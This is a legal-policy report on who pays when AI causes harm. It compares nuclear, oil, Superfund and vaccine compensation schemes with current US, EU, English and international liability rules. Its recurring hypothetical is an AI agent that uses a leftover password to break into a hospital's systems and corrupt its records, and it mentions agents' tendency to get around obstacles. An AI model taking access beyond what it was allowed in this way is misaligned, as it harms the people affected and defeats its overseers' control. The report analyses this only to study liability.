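Tankers trading in breach of sanctions now threaten the first layer. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports fears that the Fund would have to pay more if an owner or insurer failed to pay its share. Some governments also fall short. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had not filed all their reports on oil received, and the Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. The Fund puts pressure on such governments by postponing payment to public authorities in a country with two years of missing reports, but it still pays private victims there.

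Copying the oil system has been slow even within shipping. Governments agreed on a similar fund for chemical cargoes in 1996 and revised the agreement in 2010, but it had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The Funds' director expects it to take effect in 2027.

### Toxic waste and liability for the past

Under the nuclear and oil rules, companies know in advance what an accident could cost them. The American Superfund law of 1980, by contrast, charged companies for waste they had dumped before the law existed. Congress passed it after residents of Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that a chemical company had buried some 20,000 tons of waste under their neighbourhood decades earlier.

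Four groups can be liable for cleaning up a toxic waste site: its present owner, whoever owned or ran it during the dumping, the companies that sent waste there, and transporters who chose the site. Their liability is strict and usually joint and several, so a company that followed the rules of 1965 and supplied a tenth of the waste may have to pay for the whole cleanup. If no one can pay, a federal trust fund covers the cost. Taxes on oil and chemicals supplied that fund until they lapsed in 1995. Congress did not fully restore them until 2022, and general taxpayers paid much of the cost in between.

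The law has made polluters do a lot of clean-up work. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, counted clean-ups at 870 sites under agreements and orders worth about $25 billion. The programme has also been slow. By then, after 45 years, the EPA had removed 459 sites from its list of the worst ones, about a quarter of all those it had ever listed, and 1,343 remained. That share understates progress, because a site can stay listed for decades after the main work is done while the groundwater recovers. NGWA's *EPA finalizes deletion of six full sites and two partial sites* (2026) reports further removals in August 2026. The EPA's *Superfund Solutions Initiative* (2026) promises faster decisions at the remaining sites.

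Much of the early money went to lawyers. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), a RAND Corporation study by Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon, found that the insurers it examined spent about 88% of their money on legal and other transaction costs, mostly disputes with their own customers over whether old policies covered the pollution. The figure was 21% for five large industrial companies, which were doing more of the cleanup. Joint liability meant the government didn't have to prove each company's share, but the companies then spent years arguing about the shares among themselves.

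Courts can divide a cleanup bill when the facts allow it. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), a chemical distributor had contaminated its own land and a neighbouring plot it rented from two railways, then gone bankrupt. The trial judge calculated the railways' share by multiplying three fractions: their plot made up 19% of the site, the distributor had rented it for 45% of its time in business, and the chemicals that had leaked there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. This gave about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted this, and the government had to bear the bankrupt company's share.

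The Court also decided that Shell, which had sold the distributor its chemicals, owed nothing. Shell knew that deliveries often led to small spills, but it had not intended to dispose of anything. An AI developer that knows some of its customers are careless could make the same argument under a law worded like Superfund. Legislators who wanted suppliers to pay for foreseeable misuse would have to write that into the law.

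Lower courts have upheld Superfund's retroactive liability, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it directly. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment but allows some retroactive civil liability. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The Court found that spreading the cost to those who had profited from the miners' work was rational. It said it would hesitate to justify such a law by deterrence or blame, because the companies might not have known of the danger and could no longer change what they had done.

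*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) limited retroactive liability. Eastern had stopped mining coal itself in 1965, but a 1992 law required it to help fund health care for its retired miners, at an estimated cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five of the nine justices found this unconstitutional, four because they thought the law took Eastern's property without compensation and the fifth, Justice Kennedy, because he thought it violated due process. Lower courts have continued to apply Superfund to old dumping, partly because it makes polluters pay for contamination they helped cause, whereas Eastern had left the industry before miners were promised the lifetime care that the 1992 law enforced.

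These cases suggest that Congress could pass an AI liability law in 2029 that made developers pay for harm done by models they had released in 2026. The law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it compensated victims than if it punished developers. An investor who had sold their stake years before the harm would have a stronger objection than the developer, closer to Eastern's.

A retroactive law comes too late to change the conduct it covers, but a developer that thinks it may have to pay under one has a reason to test its models now. The effect is probably weak, since the developer may doubt that Congress will act or expect to be bankrupt by then. It is also hard to insure against a law that hasn't been written yet.

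### Vaccines

In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of whooping-cough vaccine, claiming that it had damaged their children's brains. Later research gave little support to the claim, but by then several manufacturers had stopped making the vaccine and doctors were running short of it. Congress responded in 1986 with a programme that pays injured people whether or not anyone was at fault.

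The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine protects against, so the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25 a dose. An injured person must first claim from the government's fund, in a special court. An official table lists the injuries covered for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. For example, if the table lists severe allergic reaction for a vaccine and a patient has one within four hours, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For injuries outside the table, the claimant must prove that the vaccine was the cause.

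The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, but pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress did not link these limits to inflation, and $250,000 now buys about a third of what it did in 1986. A claimant who dislikes the award may reject it and sue. But in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that nobody can sue a manufacturer over a covered vaccine's design, which rules out many of the lawsuits manufacturers had feared.

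The programme has paid out more than $5 billion, and about half of the claims decided have led to compensation. In most of the compensated claims, the two sides settled without the government accepting that the vaccine was the cause. Settling this way gets money to families whose cases science can't resolve, but also to some whose illness had nothing to do with the vaccine.

Small differences in design greatly affect how many people a no-fault scheme pays. The United States put Covid vaccines under a separate emergency programme, with a one-year deadline for claims, no payment for pain and suffering and no appeal to a court. By mid-2025 the programme had received more than 13,000 Covid claims and paid fewer than 100.

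No-fault schemes can also work across borders. Tran describes one for the vaccines sent to poorer countries during the pandemic. It covered people in conflict zones and in countries without strong courts or insurers. They would have had little hope of suing a foreign manufacturer, and AI users and bystanders in such places face the same obstacle.

A levy of one euro a month on 100 million AI subscriptions would raise €1.2 billion a year, enough to compensate 120 hospitals that each lost €10 million. Tran objects to state-backed schemes of this kind because vaccination protects the public as a whole, while AI is mainly a commercial product. If the state pays, the public bears the losses while the companies keep the profits. This objection is weaker against a levy on the companies or their customers.

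The bigger problem is that a flat levy doesn't reward care. A careless manufacturer pays the same 75 cents as a careful one, and the limits on lawsuits remove much of the remaining financial pressure to be careful. This is tolerable for vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration examines each product before anyone may sell it. If AI companies received the same protection from lawsuits during the transition, no regulator would be examining their products before release.

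### Matching these systems to AI

Each of these systems relies on some combination of four conditions: an identifiable operator, an event limited in time and space, an insurable loss and a traceable cause. Three kinds of AI harm meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Harm | Identifiable operator | Bounded event | Insurable loss | Traceable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | Yes | Yes, though illness may appear decades later | Up to a limit | Yes for evacuation costs, rarely for cancer |
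| Tanker spill | Usually | Yes | Up to a limit | Usually |
| Chemical dump | Often several, some bankrupt | No | Hardly | To a site, less easily to one company |
| Vaccine injury | Yes | Yes | Not reliably in the 1980s | Presumed for listed injuries |
| AI agent breaks into a hospital | Probably, but several candidates | Yes | Yes, at €10 million | If someone kept logs |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Often not | No | In part | Rarely |
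| AI catastrophe | Perhaps | Perhaps not | No | Perhaps |

The hospital's case looks most like a tanker spill because it has a date, a place and a loss that an insurer could pay. The main difficulty is deciding whom to treat as the operator. A reactor has one licensed operator, usually a large company, but an AI agent may have a developer, a deployer and a user, and Tran doubts that a small deployer could bear liability for a whole system. Making the developer solely liable would let a careless deployer escape liability, and Germany and Austria raised the same objection about negligent suppliers when European countries negotiated their nuclear treaty. The oil treaties handle this better, because the shipowner pays the victim first and can then sue whoever was at fault.

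The oil treaties also have a simple way of enforcing insurance. Every tanker carries a certificate of cover, and a port can check it even if the ship's home country doesn't enforce the rule. Cloud hosts could make a similar check and refuse to run agents whose deployers have no certificate. This would miss agents that people run on their own machines, much as port checks miss tankers that stay at sea.

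Voice-cloning fraud is more like chemical waste, with many contributors. Superfund lets the government collect from any contributor it can find, which works because the contaminated land stays where it is and old invoices show who sent waste there. A fraudster's phone call leaves much less evidence, so a fund financed by all voice-cloning companies would be more practical than a search for the right defendant. Each company could pay according to its sales or computing power, because a levy can be based on a rough measure of who benefits, without proof of who caused what.

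Any fund would first need to define the event that triggers payment, and Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". It would also need a deadline for claims. Tran notes that the European nuclear treaty generally allows ten years for property damage, while later amendments allow thirty for personal injury because cancers take so long to appear. A break-in at a hospital is noticed within hours, but a model that gave slightly wrong advice on medicine doses might do harm for years before anyone noticed.

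No limit in the table would come close to covering a $1 trillion catastrophe. The nuclear pool would cover about 1.6%. A government might pay more, as Spain did after the *Prestige* spill, but the total there was in the low billions, which the state could still pay.

For smaller harms, the vaccine table may be the most useful precedent. A law could presume that an AI agent caused the damage if it had logged in to the hospital's system and the records changed within, say, a day. The deployer would then have to show that something else was to blame. The hospital would need the agent's logs to prove the login and the timing, so the law would also have to require companies to keep them. Missing logs would have to count against the company that should have kept them.

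## What private liability law provides and what is proposed

The vaccine programme spares many claimants from proving what caused their injury, which is the hardest part of a lawsuit. Someone harmed by AI in the United States usually has to prove causation and much more. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that Congress has passed no statute on liability for AI agents. Most claims therefore rest on state tort law that judges developed for cars, medicines and machinery.

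### Negligence

If Calo is right that courts will rarely hold AI makers strictly liable, plaintiffs will have to show that a company was at fault in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define how careful a company has to be. Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

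Courts judge care by what a reasonable company would have known when it acted, so the date of the conduct matters even without new legislation. A developer whose agent used a stray password in 2023 can more plausibly claim ignorance of the risk than one whose agent did so after the widely reported break-ins of 2026. Claims also expire, often two or three years after the injury or its discovery, which is a problem for people who find out late that AI was involved. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, gives the example of job discrimination, where applicants may never learn that an AI system contributed to the harm.

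Plaintiffs don't always have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is harder in the invented case because the developer, the deployer and the wholesaler can each blame another's decision.

The hospital also faces an obstacle that an injured patient would not. Many American courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, where the defendant neither injured the plaintiff nor damaged its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost when a leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of residents, including their customers, from their homes. The hospital would argue that the agent damaged its property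 by altering its records, but the law is unsettled on how far data counts as property for this purpose. If the argument failed, the hospital might recover nothing for its cancelled operations, however careless the companies had been.

Under the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim with at least $5,000 of losses can sue, but only over intentional access. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to attribute to a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Weil thinks existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. That could happen if everyone took reasonable care. If someone was careless, the victim can still sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

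### Whether software is a product

In a product liability case, the court examines the product more than the conduct of the people who made it. The plaintiff must show that the particular item departed from its design, that the design was defective, or that the warnings were inadequate. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

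The court must also accept that the AI system is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines products as tangible goods and other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be. An AI agent that scrambles a hospital's ordering records looks more like a product than a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom, which looks much like the book.

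Courts have begun to accept some AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. This early ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that product law usually looks at a design fixed at the time of sale, but an AI system can be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data.

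### Abnormally dangerous activities

If a court treated frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, the hospital would not need to prove a defect or carelessness. Calo's doubt depends on judges seeing AI as socially useful. Under the 1977 version of the *Restatement*, judges weigh an activity's value to the community, along with how common it is and whether reasonable care can remove the risk. The newer version leaves out social value and defines an abnormally dangerous activity as one that is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes care.

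*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how hard this is to establish. A railway tank car leaked a toxic and flammable chemical near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. The appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable, reasoning that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. An AI developer could likewise argue that tighter permissions would have kept the agent out of the hospital. But that argument helps the hospital prove that someone was negligent, while arguing that nobody knows how to control such agents strengthens the case for strict liability.

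A legislature could settle the matter by statute. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for American states that would declare frontier AI ultra-hazardous when it causes catastrophic harm. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argues that victims would otherwise struggle to prove a defect. Only frontier developers would be liable, not start-ups, universities, deployers or users. A €10 million failure at one hospital would probably not count as a catastrophe. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) might help the hospital more because it would class frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability along the supply chain.

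### What AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". According to Mondaq, this wording covers the whole supply chain, including a business that bought the system and cannot see how it works.

Companies had hardly used the defence. An analysis by the California Legislature found that no court had tested it. Defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments, such as free speech and Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The best-known attempt to use the defence was in Canada, where Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity and lost.

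Plaintiffs must still prove their claims under AB 316, which does not create strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. If the hospital sued in California and a jury found it 20% at fault for leaving the old password in a shared file, its €10 million claim would shrink to €8 million. The deployer could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Because these arguments are so similar, the statute may change how defendants word their defence more than it changes the outcome of cases.

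It's less clear whether AB 316 helps someone harmed in 2025. California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier events unless the legislature clearly said so. But a judge might treat AB 316's ban on one argument as a rule about how to conduct trials, and apply it to any trial held after the law took effect.

### Bills before Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law will work better than new safety rules. But existing law has the gaps described above, and members of both parties have proposed changing it.

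| Proposal | Stage | When a developer would pay | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (2025) | Bill | Not for most errors when a licensed professional uses the AI, if the developer has published certain documents | Lummis (Republican) |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Bill | For careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Durbin (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) |
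| Trump America AI Act (March 2026) | Discussion draft | For negligence, a broken warranty, or under strict liability | Blackburn (Republican) |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Announced bill | For hacking by an agent, if the developer had reason to know of the ability and lacked reasonable safeguards | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Discussion draft | For harm by its agents, even if it took reasonable care | Trahan (Democrat) |

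#### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Congress's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make every AI system a product under federal law. It defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that an unplanned ability to hack fell outside the design. Plaintiffs would normally have to show a reasonable alternative design, but a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident. A product that broke a safety regulation would be defective with respect to the danger the regulation addresses. The developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had "exercised all possible care".

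A deployer would be liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise the court would dismiss the claim against it, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. This comes close to channelling liability to the developer, with the deployer as guarantor, and it has the usual weakness of channelling, which is that a careless deployer can escape liability. The software firm in the invented case might do so, because giving its agent far too much access may be neither a substantial modification nor deliberate misuse.

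The guarantee also works in only one direction. When both companies are at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. If the deployer caused 70% of the hospital's loss and went bankrupt, a developer that caused 20% might owe just €2 million. The Institute for Law & AI recommends full joint and several liability for harms involving AI, and suggests limiting powerful developers' ability to pass responsibility to others by contract. The AI LEAD Act would partly address such contracts by voiding terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms now make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

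A hospital might not be able to sue under the Act. The Act defines harm to include financial injury and defines a person to include companies, but its enforcement section lets only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. American courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being. This may be a drafting mistake, since the sponsors say they want to protect businesses too.

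No other proposal in the table is known to reach as far back as the Act would. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would apply to any suit filed after enactment, regardless of when the conduct or harm occurred. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives the time limit for suing as four years. If Congress passed the Act in January 2028 and the four years ran from the injury, someone harmed by a chatbot in June 2025 could sue until June 2029. The same summary warns of due process objections, and the coal-mining cases suggest that compensation would survive them more easily than the civil penalties the Act also allows.

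Durbin argues that companies will design for safety once victims can sue them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots. Critics say that the bill would stifle innovation or that its standards are too vague.

#### The CLAIM Act and the hacking bill

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The hospital is such a third party, so a rule of this kind would move its €10 million loss to the developer without a long argument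 about which tests a careful company would have run. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment, however, and the details that decide who gets paid could change before Trahan introduces a bill.

Trahan intends the new claim to apply alongside state law. She has also worked on a federal safety bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In explaining an early version of that bill, her office promised to preserve product liability and other common-law claims (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

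The Hawley–Murphy bill addresses the problem of intent in hacking law. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Either could face criminal as well as civil liability. Hawley's example is an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Because the test for developers is a form of negligence, a hospital harmed by an agent with reasonable safeguards would still bear its own loss.

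Marsha Blackburn's much longer draft combines claims like those in the AI LEAD Act with many other rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also repeal Section 230 after two years, removing a defence that AI companies have already tried.

#### Shields for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis wants to shield AI developers from liability when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use their systems. Her office told NBC News that old liability rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk "even when trained professionals are using these tools". PYMNTS reports that her RISE Act would give a developer immunity only if it published key design specifications and a model card, which describes how a model works and where it performs badly. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

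Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a scan and the radiologist misses it too. The patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. If the radiologist had been reasonably careful, the patient would get nothing. The shield makes some sense where a professional can check the AI's work, but a model card doesn't help a radiologist notice one mistake among thousands of correct readings. The shield also gives a developer no reason to fix a weakness it has disclosed. The invoicing agent would fall outside the Act because no licensed professional was using it.

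MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state bills that would shield companies from liability if they follow good risk management practices, such as a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These bills would reward some precautions, but a framework broad enough to suit every company is unlikely to specify how much testing is enough for an AI developer. The Fulcrum describes a broader national policy proposal under which developers would not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. That would leave fraud victims to pursue the fraudsters, whom they usually can't find.

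Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) treats shielding companies from liability as one of three approaches, alongside assigning blame and providing quick relief for victims, and suggests combining them. A sensible combination would make a company's immunity depend on an outside audit and pay victims from a fund, something none of the shields described here includes.

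States are moving in the opposite direction too. MultiState lists bills in Illinois and New York that would treat AI as a product. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that a New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers pay for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill cleared one committee in October 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supports it, while critics fear lawsuits over trivial violations. Because the bill protects only users, people harmed by someone else's chatbot would still need a different law.

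### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud. American courts are still deciding that question case by case. Under the directive, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The company that built the system is liable to the victim for the full amount, and so is the maker of a defective component, which probably includes the developer of the underlying model.

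The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. Suppose a patient's condition worsens because the hospital had to cancel an operation. Once the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

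Only human beings can claim under the directive, so the patient could use these rules but the hospital could not. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the claimant doesn't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the claimant doesn't use for work at all. The hospital's €10 million loss also falls outside these categories. The hospital would have to rely on its contracts or on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

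Companies keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot argue that its own engineers hadn't read the research. It must also show that the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the product was under its control. A company that can update its model remotely therefore loses the defence once researchers discover the problem. Member states that abolished the defence under the old rules, as Finland and Luxembourg did, may continue to exclude it. Others may remove it only for particular kinds of product, and only where the public interest justifies it. For AI agents, the outcome will probably depend on whether a court describes the defect as an agent's use of one particular password or as a known tendency to get around obstacles.

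Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. The exemption doesn't extend to a company that builds such software into a commercial product, so a patient harmed by the product can still claim from that company. But if a fraudster downloads a hobbyist's voice-cloning model, the victim has no manufacturer to sue. It will be harder to decide whether the exemption covers large companies that give models away and profit from them indirectly.

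The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. An agent first sold in November 2026 that injures someone in 2030 could therefore still fall under the old directive of 1985, which lacks the new presumptions and leaves unresolved a dispute over whether software counts as a product. A substantially modified product counts as a new one from the date of the change. A model that its developer retrains in 2027 in a way that adds new dangers would therefore come under the new rules, but one that receives only small fixes would not. Victims will also depend on their governments to act on time, since an EU directive does not bind private companies until a country writes it into national law.

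Another gap, similar to the one in the mushroom case, concerns harmful information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The new directive also does not treat information as a product, so companies may argue that a chatbot's wrong medical advice is information even though the chatbot is software.

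### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped the hospital, because companies as well as people could have brought claims under it. If a claimant showed that a company broke a relevant duty of care and that the AI's output caused the damage, and it was reasonably likely that the breach led to the output, the court would have presumed that it did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

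The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of governments and the European Parliament agreeing on it. Technology companies had lobbied against it. Some members of the Parliament thought it unnecessary so soon after the AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in Parliament, objected that victims would now face different fault rules in every country and that this uncertainty would favour large companies. His objection is especially relevant to businesses harmed by AI, since they cannot claim compensation under the product directive.

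### England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement after consulting on a draft. The statement does not bind courts, but judges may find it persuasive. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), a case about a ransom paid in bitcoin, the High Court adopted the taskforce's earlier view that assets like bitcoin are property.

The statement describes existing law, so it creates no new cut-off date. Britain's 1987 product liability statute follows the old European directive, and it is doubtful whether it covers software sold without a physical object. The EU's reform does not change the law in England. A patient there would therefore usually have to prove negligence, even if the same company sells the same product in France under the new rules.

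English law has its own version of the rule on financial loss, which could limit the hospital's claim. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a metal works. The factory recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four further melts while the power was off. On that reasoning, the hospital could claim for repairing its records, if a court counted them as damaged property, but perhaps not for the operations it could not carry out. Even a legally sound claim can be too risky to bring, because the loser in England normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. A large hospital might take that risk against a frontier developer, but a patient or a small clinic probably would not.

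## What international law asks of states

A hospital that cannot recover its loss from a foreign company might try to claim it from the government that let the company operate. It can rarely bring that claim itself, so its own government usually has to. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, can decide the case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986 and China has none, so a claim against either would probably end in negotiation. The law would still affect how much the injured state could reasonably ask for.

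### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The best-known precedent began with a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide fumes drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932 and $78,000 for later damage. The United States had claimed about $2 million for the later damage. The tribunal also ordered limits on the smelter's emissions.

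The Trail Smelter tribunal didn't have to decide when a state is responsible for a private company, because Canada had agreed in a 1935 treaty to pay whatever the tribunal awarded. Lawyers still often cite the case to show that states must answer for polluters in their territory.

The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under the articles, a state is responsible if conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

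International law attributes to a state, as its own, the conduct of its officials, of bodies that exercise governmental powers, and of private parties who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ reads "control" narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. A government that buys an AI model or subsidises a data centre is much further from control than the United States was. But if an intelligence agency told a developer to use its AI agents to attack a foreign hospital, the attack would be attributed to the state.

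A state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain private people. The ICJ's Tehran hostages case (1980) involved both kinds of responsibility. Militants stormed the American embassy in 1979. The Court did not treat the attack as Iran's act, but it held that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The Court found that from that point the militants were acting for the state, so holding the hostages was Iran's own act.

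Most frontier developers are private companies pursuing their own business, so a claim against their home state will usually depend on what the state failed to do.

### Reasonable efforts to prevent harm

The relevant standard is due diligence, which means that a state must make reasonable efforts to stop activities under its control from harming other states. A second text that the Commission adopted in 2001, on preventing transboundary harm, applies this standard to lawful but hazardous activities. The state should require operators to get its permission, and it should assess the risk and notify and consult the states likely to be harmed. The text covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so a government could not ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe just because it thought one unlikely.

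A state can meet the due diligence standard even if the harm happens, because the standard concerns the state's efforts. Suppose the developer's home state licenses AI agents, checks the developer's tests and investigates accidents, but an agent still breaks into the hospital abroad. The state has probably done enough and owes nothing. The hospital's government would have a much better case if the home state had received reports of three similar break-ins and done nothing, despite having the power to act. As with negligence, victims bear the losses that occur even when everyone has been careful.

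Even a state that broke its duty may not have to pay. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the ICJ held that Serbia had failed to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. The court awarded no compensation, because it could not be sufficiently certain that an attempt would have succeeded. A home state could make the same argument about AI. If proper licensing would have prevented four break-ins out of ten, the hospital's government would struggle to prove that this break-in was one of the four.

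The Commission's text on prevention is also limited to harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences", such as smoke or floodwater. Flooding caused by an AI system that opened a dam's gates would clearly qualify, but fraud with cloned voices would not. The hospital's case is harder to classify, since the agent altered only data but patients lost their operations.

States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but it described this as a voluntary norm. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a specific rule of customary law on this. Australia would face this uncertainty if it made a claim over the intrusion into one of its government portals.

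### Paying victims when the state was careful

In 2006, the Commission addressed the remaining loss with principles for allocating it among those involved. Under these principles, victims of transboundary damage should receive prompt and adequate compensation. Each state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. Where appropriate, the state should also set up an industry fund. If the money still runs short, the state should ensure that more is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to its courts as its own citizens.

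In the hospital's case, the operator's insurance might pay €3 million of the €10 million loss and an industry fund €5 million. The home state should then ensure that the last €2 million is available, though the principles don't require the money to come from taxpayers. The principles are only recommendations, and they have the same limited scope as the text on prevention.

The principles define the operator as whoever was in command or control of the activity at the time of the accident. For the invoicing agent, that could be the wholesaler or the deployer, but probably not the developer. The principles also allow states to make someone else liable where appropriate, so a national law could name the developer. But if states made different choices, each might direct the hospital to seek compensation in another country.

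Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is strictly liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Liability for damage in space requires fault. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. States that launch together are jointly and severally liable.

| Rule | Who pays first | What the injured side must show | The state's part |
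|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The responsible state | A breach by the state, and that it caused the loss | Pays for its own breach |
| 2006 principles | The operator | Damage and its cause | Makes sure that enough money is available |
| Space convention, damage on the ground | The launching state | Damage and its cause | Pays however careful it was |

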